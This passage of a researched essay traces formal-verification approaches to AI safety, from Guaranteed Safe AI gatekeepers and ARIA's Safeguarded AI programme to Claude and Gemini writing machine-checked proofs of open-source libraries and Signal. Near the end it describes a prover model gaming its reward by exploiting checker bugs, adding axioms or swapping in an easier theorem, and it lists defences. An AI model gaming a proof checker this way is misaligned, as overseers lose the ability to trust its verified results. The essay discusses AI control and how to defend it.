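Some of the Berkeley researchers began to work on this. In 2017 all three joined Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher who also worked on AI alignment, to study how a car could learn what a person wants from comparisons. A person watches two simulated drives and picks the better one. The program scores each drive as w · F, where F lists features such as speed and distance from other cars, and w sets how much each one counts. Every answer rules out some values of w or makes them less likely, and the program chooses the next pair to narrow down w as much as possible. The method replaces a written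 specification with an estimated one, which is more realistic for driving style but gives a verifier no firm requirement to check.

### The National Science Foundation programme

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and its main funder, Good Ventures. The programme had a planned budget of $20 million over two years, not much more than DARPA's budget for Assured Autonomy in 2019 alone. Dan Hendrycks, an ML safety researcher who helped bring the programme about, said it had taken a year of negotiation.

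The call for proposals borrowed from both communities. As in formal methods, applicants had to state precisely what safety guarantee the whole system would offer and support it with rigorous evidence, either a mathematical proof or an analysis backed by experiments. But the call said that proving a learned component safe for every possible input might be impossible, and it expected many guarantees to cover systematically generated test conditions instead. It invited work on monitoring and on the internal logic of trained models, but excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at ordinary tasks. This restriction reflects ML safety researchers' worry about speeding up AI development.

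Hendrycks described the programme to other safety researchers as one for empirical research, though a verification researcher might not have read the call that way. The first awards, announced in autumn 2023, came to $10.9 million. Hoang-Dung Tran, who had helped to find the ACAS Xu collisions, and Weiming Xiang received money for a joint project on assessing the safety of learned systems. Huan Zhang, who leads the development of α,β-CROWN, also received an award. Other awards went to control theorists and to machine learning groups, such as Sharon Li's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which studies how models can recognise unfamiliar inputs. Control theorists often prove that a system stays within safe limits but seldom use formal methods tools, so the formal methods share of the programme depends largely on whether their projects are counted as formal methods.

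## The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

At about the time of the National Science Foundation's first awards, MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, argued that only proof would be enough to keep powerful AI under control. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) described a world in which powerful computers run only programs that come with a proof of safety.

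In May 2024 both joined a group of 17 that published a broader proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applied the term "Guaranteed Safe AI" to any approach that gives an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The group included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had warned of catastrophic risk, and the formal methods researchers Sanjit Seshia, Jeannette Wing and Clark Barrett, a co-developer of Reluplex. ARIA, the British research funding agency, was starting a similar £59 million programme at the time, directed by David Dalrymple. Critics argued that the guarantees would cover little of what makes advanced AI dangerous.

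### Computers that ask for a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro started from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. The supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, so even a hostile AI system could write the code.

The plan works only because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker of about 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof means searching strings of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With two possible symbols at each position, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates of length 100, or about 10³⁰. If a prover can split the goal into two independent parts, each with a proof of length 50, it has to search only 2 × 2⁵⁰ candidates,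 or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become very good at both the splitting and the searching.

They did not expect most of the deployed programs to be neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and AI would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code, either by writing the code directly or by using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers. Chips and operating systems would follow a worldwide standard and run only code with a suitable proof. Secure hardware would apply the same kind of check to physical actions. To stop a terrorist from making and spreading a virus, for example, the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof.

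Tegmark and Omohundro called provable safety the only path to controllable AI, and based the claim on Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argued that since a computer has finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a powerful AI may find. This is correct in principle for a fully described finite machine, because someone could check every state. But even a few hundred bits of memory allow too many states to check one by one, and the shortest proof may be too long to write down, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

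### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues wanted developers of powerful AI to meet standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and thought testing alone would not be enough to meet them. They drew a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

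Their guarantee has the form

P(A violates S, according to W) ≤ δ.

A is the AI system. S is the safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects on the world. W is the world model, a mathematical description of how A's outputs change the world. The verifier has to show that the inequality holds, and δ is a level of risk that society should ideally choose by collective deliberation. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which Seshia also co-wrote, used much the same parts in 2016. The newer proposal applies them to far more general systems and allows bounds on probability as well as outright proofs.

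Each part comes in numbered levels, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
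| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 4: logic whose terms rely on neural networks | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 4: automated red-teaming; 6: tests that would eventually cover every input | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

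An ordinary proof that a program sorts lists correctly has a Level 5 world model, because it holds whatever happens outside the computer. The image generator in the Stanford taxiing proof would be at Level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above, and that one system can combine strict models of its sensors with looser models of the people around it.

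One of the proposal's examples is a self-driving car. The specification is a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others, so the car might cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone. The world model covers a set of driving scenarios, including the car's parts, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. Experts write some of this model, and software learns the rest from data. During the drive, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with fewer rules to satisfy and weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

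The model has to be extremely accurate. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the car updates its plan ten times a second, it takes 36,000 steps in an hour. With ε at one in a million, the formula shows only that the guarantee has at least a 96.5% chance of lasting that hour. A lapse would not necessarily cause a crash, but limiting lapses to one in ten million hours would require an ε below about three in a trillion.

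### Verifying the weights

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer at Anthropic, attended the workshop where the group drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and turned down co-authorship. In a later talk, Hatfield-Dodds called formal verification overrated, arguing in part that the weights of a large neural network are too intractable for anyone to prove anything useful about them.

Omohundro mostly agreed, replying that interval bounds work for simpler networks but are unlikely to be practical for transformers. The proposals therefore put a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The AI can run any computation, but it has to supply a proof with each program or action, and the gatekeeper blocks anything whose proof fails the check. This is much the same idea as the small filter Gerwin Klein had recommended to Muehlhauser, except that the AI now does the proving.

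Research on small transformers supports the objection. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained tiny models to output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists, and a computer can establish a model's exact accuracy by testing them all. With ten numbers, there are about 10¹⁸ lists, far too many to test.

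Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the model works. The model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can bound how much more the model attends to larger numbers, and how much the other numbers can affect the output, without running the model on every list. They tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of the model and usually gave looser bounds, but more accurate explanations of the model tightened those bounds.

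Their main obstacle was the small, unexplained irregularities in the weights. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer in the same wrong direction. In the worst case, 10,000 errors of size 0.01 add up to 100, although the total is typically about 1 if the errors are independent and equally likely to have either sign. In a deep network, each layer would add to the worst case, so the bound could soon become useless.

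The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to use the smaller number. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed "heuristic arguments", which treat quantities as independent until somebody shows a connection between them. For two quantities X and Y, the default estimate of the average of XY is

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y],

and an argument that X and Y tend to rise together would change it. Such an estimate is not sound, because an unnoticed connection can make it badly wrong. It might still be far more informative than a worst-case bound.

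In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared ways of estimating the probability of very rare outputs from small language models. A method that extrapolated from the models' internal values did better than plain random sampling. Importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to produce the rare output, did better still. Heuristic arguments are therefore a promising theory, but they have not yet outperformed good sampling in practice.

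The gatekeeper avoids most of these difficulties, but the plan to turn networks into ordinary code does not. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that a network's advantage lies in learning, so code that copies what it learned should work just as well. They may be right about arithmetic or sorting. For translating text or recognising pedestrians, nobody knows whether any program is both as good as the network and simple enough to verify.

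### Moving the difficulty into the world model

In a 2024 critique of both proposals, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers from AI are in the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which anyone could derive what a new molecule will do to a person. A gatekeeper therefore moves the difficulty from the network to the world model. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objected that reality is complicated and largely unknown.

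Omohundro replied that the standard model of particle physics and general relativity together give physicists a complete theory of everyday phenomena. Engineers, including chip makers, already build on this theory with simplified models and design rules. But knowing the equations does not mean being able to use them, and engineers rely on measurements where they cannot. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

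Nora Ammann, another member of the group, gave a better reply in early 2025. She argued that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it includes everything that could really happen. A model that only limits a machine's temperature to below 50 degrees is vague, but it is sufficient if the specification requires the temperature to stay below 60. Astrée's ranges work the same way.

A model can include so many possibilities that nothing useful can be proved with it. André Platzer's robot stayed away from doorways because it had to allow for anything that might come round a corner. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This may work for pedestrians, whose running speed is limited. But a set covering the ways a person might respond to a persuasive chatbot would probably have to include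 every response, and then no conversation would pass the check.

Hatfield-Dodds did not believe that useful models of this kind were feasible for the properties that matter. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that advocates cited closed, well-understood settings to show that the approach could work, but general-purpose AI to explain why it was needed. This fairly describes some of the argument. Hatfield-Dodds's further claim that runtime monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect when the world stops matching that model. DARPA's researchers had planned to use monitors in this way.

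Dalrymple and colleagues gave two further answers. The first, which is sound, is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity would itself have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not show that an auditable model is possible, because the AI's own model might be a black box.

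### DNA synthesis and the allowed list

The sharpest disagreement was about whether DNA designed by AI could be proved safe. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that AI for biochemical design would produce only what was "provably safe for humans". Critics objected that nobody can write the specification for such a proof, because whether a sequence is dangerous depends on what its products do inside a body, how they spread and what somebody later combines them with.

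Omohundro answered that the proposal never involved software that works out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would have to satisfy something like

if the machine makes sequence s, then s is on the approved list.

An engineer could prove this about the machine's software with existing methods. It is a sensible safeguard but much weaker than the guarantee described in the 2023 paper, because people decide what is safe and the proof shows only that the machine follows their decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention another version, in which the machine provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That would hinder researchers less, but it would let through any dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

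An approved list has drawbacks too. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 bases, and biologists constantly order new ones, so the board would have a lot of work. Someone could also order permitted fragments and join them afterwards. The machine itself would have to resist tampering, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted sensors that detect interference and erase the machine's cryptographic keys. The problems they listed as unsolved include proving that such sensors catch every physically possible attack.

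Specifications are also a problem in software. A participant in the debate over Dickson's critique asked how anyone would prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in another computer on the internet. The proof would need a description of all those other computers, including their undiscovered bugs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, reports that when software translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the results usually follow the grammar of the formal language but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them would give false assurance.

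### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several recent papers prove that no verifier can settle every question about safety. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a task almost identical to the gatekeeper's. An AI submits programs, and the gatekeeper may approve one only if it has finite, machine-checkable evidence that the program will never do something forbidden, such as opening a safe.

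A program that searches for a solution to a puzzle, and opens the safe if it finds one, is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper that could eventually approve every safe program, and never an unsafe one, could therefore identify every search that never ends. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that this is impossible. One such program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote.

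The theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. With a limit of T steps, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program, although for some programs any reliable check will take nearly all T steps. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty came from programs designed to be difficult rather than typical ones. The gatekeeper can also meet a weaker requirement by using a checkable list that includes every program it must allow, excludes every program it must refuse, and may include or exclude any others.

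Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent under their strict definitions. A safe system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. A trusted system is one that people assume is safe. A generally intelligent system can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

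In the simplest version of the proof, system A is asked whether a certain program always stops. The program runs A to check whether the program itself will stop. If A answers that it will, the program runs for ever; otherwise it stops at once. An answer that the program stops would therefore be false, so a safe A never gives it, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and solve a problem that A cannot. By this definition, though, failing one contrived problem disqualifies a system that can do everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions may be more useful in practice.

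Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that can rewrite themselves without restriction. No algorithm can always determine in advance whether a safety property will survive the next change. A single fixed, finite system can still be verified in principle, though some cases would take an impractical amount of computing. The result is related to the problem with self-trusting systems that MIRI studied a decade earlier.

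Other proofs have the same limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result that checking an alignment property is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program, but acknowledges that checking may be easy for particular systems and properties. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity. It concludes that the field should move towards proof-based verification, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro wanted.

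These theorems allow for a gatekeeper that rejects whatever it cannot check. As Omohundro told Dickson, engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software, because they can design software that is easy to verify. But the theorems also mean that a sound gatekeeper for general programs will reject some safe ones. Developers can often rewrite a rejected program in a form that is easier to verify, so this is probably a smaller burden than writing the specification and the world model.

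### ARIA's original plan

Settling the dispute required a demonstration, which ARIA was funding. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) summed up the programme's aim as "constructing safety by design". The programme was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

The programme began in mid-2024 with three technical areas. "Scaffolding" covered the languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. It also paid social scientists to study how the public could help decide which risks are acceptable. "Machine learning" was to produce the AI that would use these tools. "Applications" would test the resulting gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

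The machine learning area of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme had £18 million for a single non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. Up to five teams received money to work on full proposals for three and a half months, according to the programme's funding page, but none of them got the £18 million.

### The cancellation and the second thesis

ARIA dropped the machine learning area in November 2025, shortly before the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the specialist team was supposed to develop, which made the team much less valuable. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough, and ARIA's chief technology officer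 suggested stopping at once.

The agency then cancelled the planned second round of applications in physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview gives another reason. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot. This made sense only if developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available, and ARIA said events had ruled this out. Existing projects could finish, including one in which the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process.

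Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, and stayed on as a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents this as normal practice, since directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension. Nothing in ARIA's account suggests a disagreement over the programme's direction, and Ammann had helped run it from the start.

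The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. It moves the £18 million into tools and gives two reasons for the new direction: AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems in large quantities. The two remaining technical areas are tooling and applications.

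Part of the tooling concerns neural certificates, which offer a way to get a quantitative guarantee without analysing every possible future. Suppose a function V gives each state x of a system a number, and that

- V(x) is never negative,
- V(x) is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and
- from any state, the average value of V at the next step is no higher than V(x).

If V meets the three conditions, the probability of ever reaching a dangerous state from a starting state x₀ is at most V(x₀). For example, if V starts at 0.01 and does not rise on average, it can reach 1 in at most 1% of cases. Finding V is hard, so researchers train a neural network to act as V and use a verifier to confirm that it meets the conditions. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on such certificates by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. The bound still depends on the world model's equations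 for which states can come next, and a better certificate does not correct errors in those equations.

Cybersecurity is the first target for applications. Ammann cites DARPA's HACMS programme, in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with a crew on board. The cost of proof had kept such methods from spreading, and AI could reduce it. ARIA now accepts proposals all year from teams that build security-critical software and prove its main security properties with AI's help. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

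Ammann wants to move on to hardware and physical systems as the tools improve. Possible targets include processors, the firmware that controls them, medical devices and energy grids.

### Which predictions held up

Tegmark and Omohundro were right about how quickly AI would advance. In 2023 they wrote that it was unreasonable to dismiss the possibility of imminent breakthroughs in automatic programming and proof. By late 2025 Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the needed skills without ARIA's funding. Language models have since written software together with machine-checked proofs.

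The political plan for Guaranteed Safe AI has done badly. It needed a worldwide standard for hardware, and ARIA no longer expects timely agreement even on a gatekeeper. Hatfield-Dodds had predicted that AI confined to narrow, verifiable tasks would be unstable and uncompetitive. The spread of openly available models fits that prediction, although ARIA did not give competition as the reason for its decision.

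The turn to cybersecurity suits both sides. Tegmark and Omohundro had listed cybersecurity first among the easier problems worth solving early, because it is easy to specify that nobody gets in without valid credentials. Hatfield-Dodds thought better software security would be very welcome but did not consider it an AI safety agenda in itself. Ammann also accepts part of the critics' argument, agreeing that as AI takes over the proofs, people have to place more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions. The programme pays for tools to help them check both.

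The central disagreement is over whether anyone can build a world model good enough to guarantee what a powerful AI does outside a computer. This has not been tested, because ARIA stopped the larger physical applications in response to AI's progress, before they could succeed or fail. A verified firewall would not settle the question, however well it resisted attack. A controller for a real power grid would be much better evidence if a bound on its failure rate held up in service. ARIA's programme is due to end in December 2027.

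## Proofs of software written by language models

ARIA turned to cybersecurity in 2026 because it expected AI to make proofs about software much cheaper. Two results from that autumn, both about ordinary software, suggest it was right. Anthropic and a start-up called Theorem used the language model Claude to write proofs that parts of 123 open-source libraries cannot crash. Google DeepMind used agents based on its Gemini models to write proofs of security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app.

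### What a proof used to cost

The usual point of comparison is seL4, Gerwin Klein's verified operating system kernel. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) puts its size at about 8,700 lines of C. The kernel took about two person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20 and was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of code. Nearly half of the 20 person-years went into tools that later projects could reuse. Even without that work, verifying a library of 100,000 lines of code at the same rate would have taken one person more than a century.

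DARPA's HACMS programme tested whether verified software would stop real attackers. Its engineers used seL4, a small verified kernel, to keep the parts of the mission computer on Boeing's Little Bird helicopter separate, without verifying everything on board. They then gave a team of attackers control of one unverified part, the camera software. The attackers never got from there into the systems that flew the helicopter. This was only a test, but it showed that such a kernel can protect a system full of unverified code.

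Language models reduced the human effort needed to write proofs in stages. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude could complete many difficult proof steps on its own but still needed an expert as "project manager". Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a proof about part of the Move programming language that took 27 working days with AI's help, against an estimated five to six months without it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude later produced a complete, computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely without help. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean. By comparison, Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem had about 60,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

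### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source libraries. For each test, a programmer writes a short function, the entry point, which accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the code under test, such as an image decoder. However fast the computer, the test covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs. At a million inputs a second, trying every six-byte string would take about nine years.

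The entry point already implies a specification, because the program should not crash whatever bytes it receives. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic and Theorem turned this expectation into a property of the compiled program. For a program P, it is roughly

for every string of bytes s shorter than 64 MB, P exits normally when it runs on s.

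A normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code). The verification query is the same as for neural networks, with a program in place of the network, the set of strings as X and the set of normal exits as Y. The property was a clever choice because nobody had to invent a specification or argue about what the library's users wanted.

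Suppose an entry point reads a first byte, n, which should give the number of bytes that follow, and then reads that many:

n = s[0]; for i = 1 to n, read s[i].

Each read is safe only if i is less than the length of s. The loop guarantees that i ≤ n, but n can be anything. On the three-byte input (10, 0, 0), the program reads past the end of the string. A proof attempt fails at exactly this point, and so reveals the missing check. If the program stops whenever n is too large, every read satisfies

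i ≤ n < length(s),

and this one line covers all the inputs with at least one byte. The empty string needs a check of its own, because it has no s[0]. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, which exposed the memory of many of the internet's servers, came from trusting a length in much this way.

Verifying a real library requires many facts like this about its loops and memory use. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted them. They run to 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each of the 239 entry points (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The total is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but length is a poor guide to difficulty. That proof established that the seL4 kernel does exactly what its specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing.

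### Compiled code and a modelled machine

The proofs are about compiled programs, the instructions that a processor runs, rather than the source code that people write. This makes the proofs longer, but they do not depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly, and compilers do have bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) adds that one mathematical description of the processor works for programs in many languages, whereas source-level proofs need a description of each language.

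Anthropic and Theorem used RISC-V, an open instruction set that is much simpler to describe than that of the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. However, Leip quotes their admission that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", usually with a more complicated version of the standard C library. The simple C library that Anthropic and Theorem used needs 14 RISC-V instructions to compare two pieces of text, while the usual one needs 316 on the x86 processor that Leip's team studied.

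That team, from the security companies Zellic and V12, started work in mid-September 2026. By the end of October it had a proof covering complete runs of an x86 program with the usual C library. The result is early, since the theorem assumes one particular processor and allows the program to crash during startup, but these limits may be removed quickly.

EconoTimes lists further conditions on the Claude proofs. Each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux. A program may still crash on an input of 64 MB or more, and a function that no entry point reaches may also crash. The theorem also does not require correct output, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it.

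Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that attempting the proofs exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years. Claude also wrote patches for bugs it found. A proof that depends on a patch protects users only once they install the corrected version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, along with specifications for those that Claude could not prove, and has invited outsiders to check the work.

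### Proving that Signal keeps messages secret

A messaging program can run for years without crashing and still leak every message. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) therefore set out to prove that Signal's code provides the secrecy its design is meant to ensure.

Signal changes its encryption keys constantly. In a simplified version, both phones calculate each new key from the last one,

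kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ),

and then delete the old key. H is a function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. A thief who steals k₅ cannot work back to k₄, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. But the thief can calculate k₆ and every key after it. The phones therefore keep mixing in fresh secrets:

kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ, rₙ).

Without rₙ, the thief cannot follow the rest of the conversation, a property called post-compromise security. Signal's Triple Ratchet is a far more elaborate version of this idea, and a handshake called PQXDH sets up the first shared secret in a way meant to resist quantum computers. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties, as well as authentication, which prevents impersonation, and the secrecy of the handshake.

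In their system, a person works with one AI agent to write the specification in Lean. Other agents then search for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel can check it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines, though the summary of *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower figure of over three million. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a German news article about the announcement, reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code.

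The proofs cover machine code for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones, so they are closer to everyday use than proofs about RISC-V. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the team analysed a small test program built around Signal's library, which handles one-to-one conversations and leaves out much of the rest of the app.

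The proofs also depend on assumptions about cryptography. The paper includes both symbolic and computational proofs. Symbolic proofs treat encryption as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing. Computational proofs let the attacker guess and calculate, and show that breaking the protocol would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve. If somebody found a fast way to solve that problem, the computational proofs would still be valid but would no longer show that the protocol is secure.

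Schock describes a useful test of the specification. The team took a separate copy of the code and put back two bugs that Signal had already fixed. In both cases the system proved that the copy was insecure. If the broken versions had met the specification, the specification would have been too weak. Two bugs are a small sample, but more verification projects should run this kind of test.

### Why the prover can be untrustworthy

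None of these results depends on trusting Claude or Gemini. The language model finds the proof, but the kernel checks it and rejects it if any step is invalid. Tegmark and Omohundro relied on this distinction when they proposed accepting software from a hostile AI.

A model that gets credit for every accepted proof may cheat by exploiting a bug in the proof checker's kernel, adding a convenient axiom, or changing the theorem into one that is easier to prove. Researchers can guard against this fairly simply by running the proof through a second, independently written kernel, listing the axioms it uses, and comparing its final statement with the one that people approved. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* suggests verifying proof checkers themselves, which seems wise because so much will depend on them.

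### Why people still have to read the specification

The kernel that checks a proof cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. This hardly matters for Fermat's Last Theorem, because anyone with some school algebra can read the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Software specifications are much longer. When the company Succinct used Claude to verify cryptography, most of the human work went into reviewing definitions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* warns that a complete protocol can mean checking a thousand lines of Lean. The Signal proofs depend on 26,000 trusted lines, including the description of the processor. That is 0.4% of the length of the proof but three times the length of the seL4 kernel's code.

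Mistakes in a specification can be hard to see. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which researchers asked a model to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model wrote the statement correctly except that it made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of a system's formal statements, but only 60.5% meant what they should. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so benefits if customers believe that experts are still necessary. The figures come from other researchers, though, and they support the point.

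Code alone does not always settle what its specification should be. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that guesses what a function should do and tests the guess on generated inputs. It found that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers explained that this apparent bug was intended behaviour, caused by a difference between calendars. A prover given the same mistaken specification, that the date must be a Sunday, would have rejected correct code.

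Three days after DeepMind's announcement, the software researcher Alperen Keles turned these difficulties into a general objection in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Keles argues that a bug report is easy to check, since anyone can run the program on the input and see it fail, but a claim of verification covers every input, and one mistake in a definition or in the model of the machine can invalidate it. Proving properties of compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still relies on the models of the processor and of Linux.

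Keles also argues that people used to assume a verified system had a meaningful specification because verification was so hard that researchers staked their reputations on it. Others then spent years reviewing and building on systems such as seL4, and still found bugs. Keles's rough guess is that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and nobody can review it all in that way. Keles is optimistic about the technique but wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

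Leip had given a partial answer two weeks earlier. A proof checker and a model of a processor need to be built only once, because every later project can use them and help find their faults. Only the statement about each program is new, and it is much shorter than the proof. This answer works well for the no-crash theorems, whose statement most programmers could understand, but less well for Signal, where defining "secure" takes expertise.

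I think Keles is right about the label but goes too far in the title. People can check a specification, as DeepMind did with the two old bugs. Both companies also published the limits of their proofs, as Keles acknowledges. Some verification researchers had already adopted the remedy. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes rewriting the documentation of Cryspen's cryptographic software to state its guarantees more exactly.

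### From proofs about networks to proofs by networks

Several of the people involved had earlier tried to prove properties of neural networks. Pushmeet Kohli, who co-wrote the Signal paper, had worked on training image classifiers with interval bounds. Lean FRO lists Kohli and Clark Barrett, a developer of Reluplex, on the steering committee of CSLib, a computer science library for Lean.

Nicholas Carlini, an author of Anthropic's account of the no-crash theorems, had previously used Reluplex to study adversarial examples and then broken many defences that came without proofs. Carlini had also shown the need for such proofs of software. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* describes a talk in which Carlini reported that a script that prompted a model to look for flaws had found 500 serious ones. Carlini and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had criticised Guaranteed Safe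 AI but welcomed better software security, both worked on the Easter study.

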